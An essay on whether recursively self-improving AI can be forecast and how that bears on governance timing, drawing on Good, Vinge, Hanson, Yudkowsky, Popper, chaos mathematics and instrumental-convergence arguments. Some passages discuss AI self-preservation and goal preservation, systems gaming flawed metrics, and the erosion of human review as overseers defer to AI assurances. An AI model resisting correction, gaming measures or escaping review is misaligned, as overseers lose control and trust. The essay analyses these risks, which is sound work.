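# How predictable self-improving AI can be, and what that means for the timing of governance

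## What self-improvement means and what there is to predict

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then help produce still better ones. The classic argument about it comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control, a condition that people who quote him often leave out.

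The argument gives a direction but no timetable, because it leaves open how long each round of design takes, how much better each machine is than the one before, and whether the improvements run out. People now use the term "intelligence explosion" for a period in which the feedback from AI to AI research compresses years of progress into months or less. Whether one will happen depends on those three unknowns. The question was academic for decades, but it matters to governments now because AI companies have begun to hand much of the work of building AI to AI, and a government that wants rules in place before some capability arrives needs to estimate when that will be.

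### A program, a successor, a laboratory

Writers disagree about how much of the work AI must do before it counts as self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) describes a working group at an AI safety event that got stuck on whether the term still applies if people do some of the steps, only approve steps, or only supply more hardware. A broad definition that allows any degree of human involvement is more useful for forecasting, because it replaces a single yes-or-no event with a matter of degree that people can measure over time. This definition also covers three quite different arrangements.

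In the simplest case, self-modification, a system changes its own code, weights (the numbers a neural network acquires in training), memory, tools or learning rule. Such changes need not improve anything. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of computer viruses that rewrite their own code to evade detection software but otherwise do the same thing as before. Improvement can also run out quickly. Yampolskiy supposes that a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own source code, might gain perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. The program runs faster, but it has no new techniques for speeding up code, so it soon has none left to apply. Yampolskiy therefore counts improvement as recursive only if the system also gets better at improving itself.

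An AI can also build a separate system to succeed it, which is the case Good had in mind. Conitzer tried a small version of this as an ordinary user, with a single instruction telling an AI model to train as large a language model from scratch as the available computing allowed. The AI did so without further help. When Conitzer then asked for improvements, it tried many, apparently with some success. The new model was still far less capable than the AI that built it, which is unsurprising given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. The experiment is good evidence that AI can carry out the steps of building an AI, but it provides no evidence that an AI can build something better than itself, which Good's argument requires.

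The third arrangement is a laboratory in which people and AI systems share the work. The whole laboratory improves, including the models, the automated tests, the computers and the way staff use them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that recursive improvement need not mean one AI rewriting itself. It separates three claims that people tend to confuse: that AI can assist research, that better AI can strengthen that assistance, creating a feedback loop, and that the process can become autonomous enough to sustain itself with little human direction. Evidence for the first does not establish the other two.

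AI systems already assist AI research, so the laboratory form of self-improvement exists now. An OpenAI employee told Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments under human direction. There is also evidence that this assistance speeds up progress. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and attributed much of a recent speed-up there to help from AI.

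Fully autonomous self-improvement does not exist yet. "We are not there yet", Anthropic writes, and figures the company released in September 2026 support this. *Anthropic Discloses Its AI R&D Automation Data* (Lü, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that AI led about a quarter of the company's research and development work by August, but that none of the work the company measured had reached the top, fully autonomous level of a six-level scale.

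The work still left to people is mostly judging which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, sees this as a reason to doubt the whole idea. He cites an experiment in which AI agents tackled research questions from papers that researchers had written but not yet published, and those researchers graded the attempts. The agents could build the setup for an experiment, but they did not take feedback well or abandon approaches that had plainly failed. Anthropic concedes the gap but answers that research taste may be one more skill that AI lacks for a time and then acquires. It adds that most progress is incremental anyway and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. The experiment is decent evidence about where the gap lies in 2026 but much weaker evidence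 about how long it will last.

A generation is one pass round the loop, from one AI system to the improved system it helps to produce, and the generation time is how long that pass takes. It may be minutes for a self-optimising program, but is more like months for a laboratory that trains large models.

### Five things one might predict

Whether self-improving AI is predictable depends on what one wants to know about it. There are at least five different things to predict, and different people need to know different ones.

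| What to predict | Who might ask | A question that turns on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The next action | A laboratory's security team | Will the agent running tonight's training job try to connect to a machine outside its test environment? |
| The result the system brings about | A head of research | If the agents get a month and a fixed computing budget, will they deliver a model that beats the present one? |
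| Goals and dispositions after a change | A safety team | The current model refuses to help make weapons. Will the successor it helps to train refuse too? |
| The speed and ceiling of capability growth | A science minister | How soon will AI do in a day what takes a research team a month, and will progress level off before then? |
| The effects on society | An employment minister | How many people will work as accountants in five years? |

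You can often know one of these and still know little about the next, especially with actions and results. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an unexpected strategy does not necessarily lead to an unacceptable outcome. A system that uses a method its designers never considered may do exactly what they wanted, or it may get a high score through a gap in how they measured success. Engineers can also know every command that a training run will execute without knowing how capable the resulting model will be.

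Goals need separate treatment because a system can keep performing well in familiar conditions while its behaviour in unfamiliar ones changes. Yampolskiy asks whether some parts of a self-improving system, such as its encoded goals or the module that checks proposed changes, would have to stay fixed from one generation to the next, much as certain stretches of DNA stay the same across related species. A proof of safety covers only a particular piece of code, so safety has to be proved again after each rewrite. Yampolskiy suspects that this is easier for slightly altered code than for a wholly new design. If so, that helps when the changes are small, but much less when each generation replaces most of the previous one.

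The table groups speed and ceiling together because both describe the trajectory, the path of AI capability over time, but they are separate unknowns. Growth could be very fast and stop soon, or be slow and continue for a long time. A feedback loop doesn't determine either one. Sienicki and Sienicki write that the loop's existence "supplies no growth law by itself", since shortages of computing power, energy, data or good ideas may hold it back. Anthropic describes three futures that differ on this point. In the first, the trend stalls. In the second, efficiency gains compound while people keep setting the direction. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the supply of computing power determines the pace of progress. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to the second and that a stall is unlikely.

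Even a perfect forecast of AI capabilities would not settle how AI will affect society. Conitzer distinguishes three levels of change that people imagine if self-improvement takes off, from mildest to most extreme. At the first, AI is a much stronger version of what exists today, far better at hacking and proving theorems but mostly confined to the digital world. At the second, it also acts directly in the physical world, running factories and building new ones, but still reasons in terms that people can follow. At the third, it conceives of the world so differently that people can see things change without understanding what is happening. Conitzer doubts that anyone has a sound way to tell which level to expect. Anthropic, meanwhile, expects slow human institutions to set the pace of change that most people experience, "even if the laboratory upstream runs at the speed of compute".

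### Points, probabilities and bounds

Forecasts also differ in form, and some of the quarrel about predictability is really a quarrel about which form people have in mind.

A point forecast gives a single value or date, which makes it easy to score but also easy to get wrong. For example, in November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Salvaggio quotes, wrote that the world was "a couple of months away" from AI as good as the best humans at AI research.

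A probability distribution spreads belief over the possible outcomes, but forecasters often publish only one probability from it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. The full distribution would also include the chance that this happens within a year and the chance that it takes until 2040. Those early and late outcomes may matter more to a government than the middle of the distribution. Probabilities are also harder to score than dates. Good forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. None did, but one miss cannot refute a probability that may have been only slightly above one half, and it takes many forecasts to show whether someone's probabilities are reliable.

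A bound rules out some outcomes without predicting which of the others will happen. Yampolskiy collects some bounds that hold for any intelligence. Physics limits how much a computer of a given size can compute, and no program can improve on perfect play in checkers, which researchers have solved completely. These bounds are about as certain as anything in the subject, but they are nearly useless to a minister because present computers are so far below the physical limits that almost any future development would stay within them.

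Nearer limits are more informative but less certain. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic cites, the part of a job that does not speed up limits how much faster the whole can go. If a tenth of the work in a laboratory must go at human pace, the whole cannot go more than ten times faster, however quick the other nine tenths become. The arithmetic is certain, but the tenth could change, since the laboratory has every reason to shrink it. Anthropic's examples from outside the laboratory also vary in how firm they are. More intelligence cannot bring an election forward to a date earlier than a constitution allows, and that limit holds unless the constitution changes. Anthropic also writes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, but this limit seems less firm, because a good enough model of the body might predict some of the late effects.

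### How far ahead is far enough

Weather and climate show that a system's averages can be predictable even when its details are not. Small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow until, after about two weeks, a day-by-day forecast is little better than the average for the season, so nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon six months from now. But anyone can forecast that July in Paris will be warmer than January, because the angle of the sun constrains the average temperature and is easy to calculate.

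Climate is more predictable than the details of the weather because outside factors such as sunlight, which the weather cannot alter, constrain it. A similarly steady average in self-improving AI cannot be assumed without an argument. The supply of chips and electricity might constrain AI for a while, but a process that improves its own methods can also change how much it gets out of each chip. Whether anything constrains AI development as firmly as sunlight constrains the seasons is one of the main points in dispute.

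The two-week limit on weather forecasts is an example of a prediction horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast stays accurate enough for a stated purpose. The horizon is a few days for planning a picnic, but it may be a season or more for deciding how much heating oil a country should store. Formally, let e(t) be the typical error of a forecast made t months ahead, and let ε be the largest error acceptable for the purpose. The prediction horizon is the longest t for which e stays at or below ε at every lead time up to t. The horizon therefore changes with the purpose, even if nobody has learned anything new about the world.

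Anthropic reports that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. Suppose a forecaster is sure that growth will be exponential but doesn't know which of the two rates will hold. After t months the two projections differ by a factor of 2^(t/4 − t/7), which reaches three after about 15 months and ten after about 31. An official who has to write a specific capability level into a licensing rule might tolerate an error of a factor of three, and so could rely on the forecast for about 15 months. One who only needs to know whether a testing agency will have serious work to do might tolerate a factor of ten, and could rely on it for about two and a half years. If a law takes two years to draft, pass and bring into force, the forecast is accurate enough to justify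 founding the agency but not to set the capability level. Real uncertainty is wider than a choice between two known rates, so both officials could rely on a real forecast for less time than this example suggests.

A forecasting horizon can also shrink without anyone becoming a worse forecaster. Suppose analysts can predict at most two generations of AI ahead. If each generation takes six months, they have a year's warning. If AI assistance cuts that to one month, they have two months' warning, but a parliament still needs as long as before to pass a law.

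Some writers, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge among the earliest, expect something more drastic than a shrinking horizon. They hold that useful forecasting ends, or nearly ends, at some identifiable point in AI self-improvement. This threshold claim could be true of a system's next action but false of its results, or true of the pace of research but false of the date by which a hospital changes its procedures. The questions are therefore which of the five become hard to forecast as AI takes over more of its own development, how suddenly that happens, and how it affects when governments should make their rules.

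## The claim that forecasting ends at a threshold

Vinge (1993) made the case for a threshold in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware over several decades. He also saw routes other than artificial intelligence. Computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman through very close connections to computers, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain.

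Vinge expected a break from earlier progress because of an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try out each solution in the world. People can try solutions out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations much faster still would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals. They would speed up progress, including the development of even more intelligent machines. He called this event the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Science-fiction writers, whose job was to work out in detail what technology might do, had already run into what he called "an opaque wall across the future".

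Speed alone would not make the future unpredictable. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would reach any human insight, and he called a human mind that was only faster "weak superhumanity". He thought the best guesses about the future would come from considering "strong superhumanity", a mind better in kind, though he admitted it was hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like.

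Vinge did not set the argument out in steps, but it needs something like these:

1. AI will exceed human ability.
2. A lesser mind cannot predict a greater one.
3. Once greater minds exist, they will shape events.
4. Therefore people cannot forecast events after that point.

The conclusion follows only if "predict" applies to the same things in every step. The second step is most plausible for actions, because if you could always predict a much better chess player's moves, you could play as well yourself. But the conclusion is about events. The event that matters in a chess game is who wins, and that is easy to predict when one player is much better. Vinge must therefore make the second step stronger and assume that the results of a greater mind's actions are as hard to predict as the actions. He must also assume that greater minds would shape nearly everything, because whatever they left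 alone would stay as predictable as before.

Despite concluding that forecasting ends at a threshold, Vinge predicted later in the essay that strongly superhuman minds would communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, and that they could copy and merge parts of themselves.

### Which premise the critics reject

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. He published the thirteen comments he received and Vinge's replies in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and two weeks of open email discussion followed. Vinge wrote in his replies that in earlier conversations people had mostly doubted that machines could ever equal the human mind, which is an objection to the first premise. This group objected most often to the second.

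*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought that several kinds of prediction about superintelligence might still be possible. One, based on physics, is that a superintelligence would probably spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Another, based on economics, is that if several superintelligences competed, some of their behaviour would follow from what it is rational for competitors to do. Bostrom also argued that people can influence the values of the first superintelligences, because people will build or become them. The superintelligences could then use advanced technology to make the world match those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that the creators might plausibly have and work out which state of the world would best fit each one.

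The argument from values uses Vinge's third premise against his conclusion, because the more power greater minds have over events, the more of the outcome can be predicted from their values. The argument works only if the creators can instil the values they intend and those values persist through later redesigns, and neither is safe to assume. The forecast would also be vague, because someone who knows that a machine values human happiness still doesn't know what it would build.

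The physicist Michael Nielsen called it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody could make useful predictions. Predictions might become much less reliable, he argued, but people could still rule out some futures, such as those that break the laws of physics. He was right, but such limits usually rule out too little to help a government. Nielsen also doubted the third premise. Humans are far more intelligent than bacteria but do not dominate them, and superhuman machines might likewise leave much of human life alone. Vinge accepted that this was possible and suggested that the machines might prefer to live elsewhere, perhaps on the surface of a neutron star. The comparison with bacteria fits current AI poorly because companies are building it to do human work.

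Hanson rejected the second premise more directly. He held that a creature with a human level of general thought can slowly come to understand more capable minds, at least in outline. If he was right, a goldfish's failure to understand people is poor evidence that people would fail to understand a superhuman mind, because a goldfish cannot think in abstract terms. Hanson also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a "mental block" that kept able people from thinking past a certain point.

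Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more moderate view increasingly plausible. On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but have extraordinarily good intuition because so much more would be going on beneath it. He still found a milder claim very credible, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and "less knowable". He had chosen the word "singularity" as a metaphor for a place where a simple, smooth model fails and people need a more complicated one, and had never meant that anything would become infinite. In a later message, *Singularity*, Hanson found it hard to object to this wording and moved the argument on to timing.

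The mild claim, that the future becomes less knowable, is probably true. But it does not imply a threshold, because forecasts can get worse gradually.

### Curves that stop at the threshold

People also use the word "singularity" for conflicting ideas. In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separates three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

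The accelerating-change school, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology feeds on itself and so speeds up. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, which let people predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Vinge's school, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon, holds that minds better than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, just as you could not know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move unless you played at its level. The intelligence-explosion school, to which Good and Yudkowsky belong, holds that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so that AI surges far beyond human ability before it reaches any physical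 limit.

Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support each other, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecast of 2099 that extends the historical growth of computing power past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can know what follows that arrival. It also contradicts the intelligence-explosion school, which expects progress to depart from the historical trend.

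A forecaster can avoid the contradiction by extrapolating the curve up to the threshold and no further. Vinge did this in 1993, and Anthropic's Jack Clark does it now. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) relies mainly on AI's steeply rising scores on a series of tests to forecast that AI will probably train its own successor by the end of 2028. At that point, Clark writes, "we will cross a Rubicon into a nearly-impossible-to-forecast future".

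This position is consistent, but it needs a reason why trends that continued through every earlier advance should fail at this one, and Clark gives only part of one. He argues that today's methods for controlling AI may stop working on much more capable systems, which is a good reason to doubt forecasts of how those systems will behave, but a weaker reason to doubt other forecasts. In the same essay, he predicts large productivity gains wherever people use AI, and companies with many computers and few employees. Three weeks later, in *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, Clark (2026) wrote that any prediction about what follows recursive self-improvement would "sound truly crazy", but he went on to predict a machine economy that separates from the human one, robots that suddenly become much more capable, and a world in which what used to take ten years happens in one. Clark,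 like Vinge, seems confident mainly in predicting that the future would be strange and fast.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had reached a similar conclusion decades earlier, with an argument that didn't involve superhuman minds. He disputed the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its course. According to *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review of his book *The Poverty of Historicism*, his main argument was that nobody can predict the course of history because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it, and nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.

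The argument depends mainly on its second step. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the argument, quotes Popper's defence of that step, that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The essay gives the internet as an example. Anyone in 1957 who had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work would already have discovered it, so it would no longer have been a future discovery.

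This argument applies to all science, not only to science done by machines, and it held as well in 1826 as it does in 2026. It therefore cannot show that forecasting ends at a threshold. If it rules out useful forecasts, people have never been able to make any, and AI changes nothing. If it allows useful forecasts, it also allows some after AI takes over research.

Popper's argument leaves room for some forecasting. Mises Wire, a free-market economics site, describes two replies to it. One is that people can foresee a discovery in outline without knowing how to make it, as some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century. The other is that people in the future will keep much of what people know today, including mathematics and scientific laws, so part of their knowledge is already available. Engineers have also been able to forecast how fast a technology improves without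 knowing the inventions involved. The hardware trend that Vinge based his dates on depended on many inventions that nobody could have described in advance. Popper's argument is strong against predicting the content of a discovery, but it applies much less to predicting how many discoveries there will be or how fast a measured ability will grow.

Forecasts might get worse if AI speeds up progress. If Clark is right that AI could fit ten years of change into one, a forecast for next year would depend on as many discoveries that haven't been made yet as a forecast for the next decade does now. Forecasters could then forecast only about a tenth as far ahead in calendar time.

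### Where the threshold might be

Anyone who claims that forecasting ends at a threshold has to say where the threshold is. The three obvious candidates are the point when AI begins to modify itself, the point when it surpasses people, and the point when it improves faster than people can review the changes. Three familiar processes provide a rough test of these candidates.

| | AlphaZero | Biological evolution | Human science |
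| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it modify itself? | Yes, its weights, though people fixed its learning rule | Yes, including the machinery that copies and repairs DNA | Yes, its instruments and methods |
| Has it surpassed people? | Yes, at a few board games | It produced people, who then outpaced it | No, people do it |
| Has it outrun human review? | Yes, nobody checked its training games one by one | Nobody reviewed it | Partly, no one can check all of it |
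| What was hard to predict? | The next move | Which species would appear | What scientists would discover |
| What stayed predictable? | That it would win | That bacteria exposed to an antibiotic tend to evolve resistance | Some rates of improvement |

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, crossed all three lines. As Yampolskiy notes, its developers did not know which moves it would choose. They could predict only that it would try to win, and it did win. This is good evidence that results can stay predictable after a system crosses the lines, but AlphaZero worked in an easy setting. The rules of Go never change, and everyone agrees on who has won. Neither is true of AI research, where the system may help choose the next goal and the test for whether that goal has been met.

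Evolution is Vinge's strongest example. An observer five million years ago who knew the usual pace of natural selection would not have predicted cities. That trend broke because human thought and culture began to solve problems much faster than natural selection did. Self-modification cannot explain the break, since life had been modifying itself for billions of years. The change was also sudden only compared with the pace of evolution. The move from hunting to farming to cities took thousands of years, and the people living through it could usually expect the next decade to resemble the present. People facing rapid AI progress would be in a worse position, because human thought and culture would then be the slower process.

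Self-modification is the weakest candidate for a threshold at which forecasting ends. Science has modified its own methods for centuries, and forecasting has not ended. A program that optimises its own code until no improvements remain even becomes easier to predict as it goes on.

Vinge had in mind something closer to the moment when AI surpasses people, but AI has been surpassing people at different tasks over decades. Machines passed the best human chess players in the 1990s and the best Go players in the 2010s, and by November 2026 Conitzer found it very hard to name concrete tasks that AI researchers were sure AI would not manage soon. Forecasting did not end at any of these points. The point at which AI gains the last ability it needs to do AI research alone might still matter a great deal. Clark thinks this ability may be creativity, and gives that as the reason for putting the chance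 of AI training its own successor by the end of 2027 at only 30%.

The loss of human review is the most serious candidate for such a threshold, because it would affect both what forecasters know and how fast the system changes. Clark says that as AI does more of the work at Anthropic, people are already moving into a "verification layer" that checks it. Staff are putting more effort into tools that show them what large numbers of AI agents are doing. But because people are often what slows the work down, staff are also looking for ways to get out of the agents' way, which conflicts with the effort to monitor them.

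Review can also fail while people are still formally in charge. Conitzer worries that people may stop understanding the process but let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares this to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people would find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI on the safety of its successor. Small errors can also add up if review doesn't catch them. Clark gives the example of a method for controlling AI that is 99.9% accurate in each generation. If the errors compound and nobody corrects them, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500.

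Even so, the loss of review would not be a wall in Vinge's sense. It can happen gradually, as people go from checking every change to checking a sample, and then to reading only a summary written by another AI. It would make the system's next action and goals hard to predict well before it affected forecasts of AI's electricity use. It also depends partly on what people decide. A laboratory can slow the loop to keep review meaningful, and, as Conitzer points out, people could turn a gradual process into a sharp decision by defining a red line.

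### A wall or a shrinking horizon

The mathematics of chaos gives a more precise picture of how forecasts can fail gradually. In a chaotic system, a small error in what the forecaster knows about the present grows exponentially. An initial error e₀ becomes, after time t,

e(t) = e₀ exp(λt),

where λ (the Lyapunov exponent) measures how fast errors grow. With ε again standing for the largest tolerable error, the prediction horizon T is the time at which e(t) reaches ε:

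T = (1/λ) ln(ε / e₀).

Because the forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error e₀, even much better data lengthen it relatively little. Measurements a thousand times more accurate divide e₀ by 1,000, which adds only ln 1,000/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon. Suppose errors double every month, so that λ is about 0.69 per month. A forecaster who starts with an error of 1% and can tolerate 50% can forecast about 5.6 months ahead, and the thousandfold improvement adds about ten months. If the system then starts running twice as fast, λ doubles and both figures halve, to about 2.8 months and five months.

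The horizon is zero only if λ, the rate at which errors grow, is infinite, or if the initial error is already as large as the tolerance. The second is possible, and human review matters because it can keep the initial error small. Weather services restart their forecasts from new observations several times a day. People who could no longer tell what an AI system was doing couldn't do this, so their errors would keep growing from the last time they understood it.

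This is only an analogy. Nobody has shown that AI development is chaotic in the technical sense or measured a λ for it. The formula also applies only if the forecaster knows the system's laws and those laws stay the same, whereas Vinge claimed that people would have to throw their models away. A forecaster with the wrong model can be badly wrong from the first day, however good the data.

AI also differs from chaotic systems such as the weather in that much of the uncertainty is about the growth rate rather than the starting point. In the earlier example of an official setting a capability level for a licence, halving the gap between the two possible growth rates would extend the forecast horizon from about 15 months to about 30. In a chaotic system, halving the initial error extends the horizon only by the time errors take to double. Better measurement may therefore give more warning in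 AI than in weather forecasting, at least while AI growth stays roughly exponential.

### A future that people could not describe

The idea of a shrinking horizon still assumes that people can say what they are trying to forecast. That assumption might fail at the third of Conitzer's three levels of outcome, where AI conceives of the world in a way people cannot follow. At the first two levels, forecasters may be badly wrong about dates and amounts, but they can still ask sensible questions, such as how many computer systems AI will break into or how many robot factories it will build. At the third level, they might not be able to list the possible outcomes, which they would need to do before assigning probabilities.

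Conitzer compares people in that position to a dog whose owner is deciding whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it would rather have dinner or go to the park first, but it cannot help choose the country. Even after the move, it understands little of what has happened and nothing of the alternative. An AI that sincerely wanted people's opinion on its plans might get answers about as useful as the dog's.

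The comparison still allows some forecasts. People who did not understand the AI's plans would be bad at predicting the changes, but they could still recognise what mattered to them. They could ask whether they would have food, clean air and a tolerable climate, and watch for signs of trouble in each.

Conitzer does not claim that the third level is likely, and he notes that Anthropic's account of self-improvement, in which human institutions are slow, seems to describe the first level or at most the second. Some people reject the third level because they think human intelligence is universal, so that people can eventually understand anything, even if slowly. This is close to Hanson's reply to Vinge. Conitzer is unsure. Quantum physics may already be at the limit of what people can grasp intuitively, and predicting the result of any experiment may not be enough to see what the physics makes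 possible. He suggests that an alien with a poor intuition for Newtonian mechanics might predict every experiment correctly and still be unable to conceive of the wheel. Human forecasters could similarly give a sound probability for every outcome they had listed and still miss the one that mattered because nobody had thought of it.

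## Predicting what a more capable system does and what it achieves

Vinge's critics mostly disputed his premise that a lesser mind cannot predict a greater one, which he had supported largely by intuition. Yampolskiy later tried to prove a version of it by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
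3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The third step is weak, because people can often predict a choice they could not have made themselves. A patient who has had the same infection five times knows what the doctor will prescribe. An aide who has read a general's orders knows where the army will march, but could not have planned the campaign. If a chess program doesn't use random numbers, a programmer can predict all its moves by running a second copy, without getting any better at chess. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI and mathematics, excludes this last case by limiting its claim to prediction "without machine aid".

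These methods would not help much with a superintelligence in a new situation. The patient does not know how the doctor will treat an unfamiliar disease, and the aide depends on orders written in terms he can understand. Running a copy of the system does not help someone decide whether to switch it on, because running the copy already means letting the system act.

Yampolskiy's conclusion is narrow, so most of these objections don't refute it. He claims only that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict a superintelligence's specific actions, and he allows that statistical predictions can do better than chance. He also accepts that people can usually predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps in between. As an example from physics, he cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these,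 people can find out exactly what the cells will do only by running the whole process, but a simpler set of rules still predicts the large-scale pattern. So even if the proof is sound, it supports a claim about actions and not Vinge's conclusion, which was about events.

### More certain of the result than of the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict each turn, but he can predict, even before getting into the car, that they will reach the airport. He also imagines a chess game between Garry Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same next move for either of them. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of who will win.

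Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* takes its name from this situation, in which someone is unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure what it will achieve. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, shows how sure one can be of the result. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

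E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.50. With a gap of 400 points, the higher-rated player's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and with a gap of 800 points it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

Meanwhile, the weaker player gets worse at guessing the stronger one's moves, but only until the guesses are no better than chance. In a position with 20 legal moves, random guesses are right about 5% of the time. After that, a wider skill gap doesn't make the guesses any worse, but it continues to make the result more certain. However, Elo ratings come from past games, so the formula works only for players with a track record.

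You can often predict where a player's moves will lead without being able to predict each move. Arbital explains this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each move by Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. RandomBlue then picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are exactly the same for both players, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a decent chance against RandomBlue.

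Suppose that in every position you assign a total probability of 5% to moves that are blunders. RandomBlue then has a 0.95^40, or about 13%, chance of playing 40 moves without a blunder, so it blunders in about 87% of games. Deep Blue hardly ever blunders, because the 5% reflected your ignorance about which moves were bad, not the machine's tendency to play them. A move you thought very unlikely is probably a mistake if RandomBlue plays it, but if Deep Blue plays it, the move probably has a strength you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner.

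This kind of prediction works even for systems with little intelligence. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable, although nobody can say when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The results are predictable because the thermostat, the driver and Kasparov each keep adjusting their actions to circumstances to reach a fixed target.

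To predict a result this way, a forecaster needs to know the system's goal, know that the system pursues it consistently, and understand the environment well enough to judge whether the system can reach it. Chess meets all three conditions, but an AI system doing research may meet none of them.

### When nobody knows the goal

People might be able to predict some of what a system will do even if they don't know its ultimate goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2014 argued that almost any goal gives an agent reason to stay in existence, keep its present goals, improve itself and acquire resources, since all of these make success more likely. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Arbital's example is a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables. You could guess that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, even if you had no idea what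 they wanted it for.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow objects that Bostrom infers too quickly that an agent is likely to pursue what would be useful to it. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt requires large sacrifices and usually fails. A robot whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first.

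Gallow then tests the thesis mathematically on an imagined superintelligence called Sia. A function D assigns a number to each complete way the world could go, representing how much Sia wants it. Nobody knows these numbers, so Gallow treats them as random. Each has the same expected value, is as likely to fall above it as below, and is independent of the others. Sia then picks the option she judges to have the highest expected value.

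For any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, so she is no more likely to prefer gathering resources to dancing than the reverse. If she makes a single choice among n options, she has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of picking each one. With three options this minimum is 25%, so a forecaster can never be more than 50% confident that she will pick a particular one.

Gallow does find some biases. When there are three or more options and the random numbers follow a bell curve, Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance. The value of an option that might lead to many different worlds is an average of many random numbers, so it tends to be middling, whereas an option that leads to a single world is more likely to be the best or the worst available.

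Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can keep them and choose between A and B later, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose A. Keeping them gives her the better of two random outcomes, while changing them gives her only one. If all three random numbers come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, so she keeps her desires two times in three. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper, disputes that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all.)

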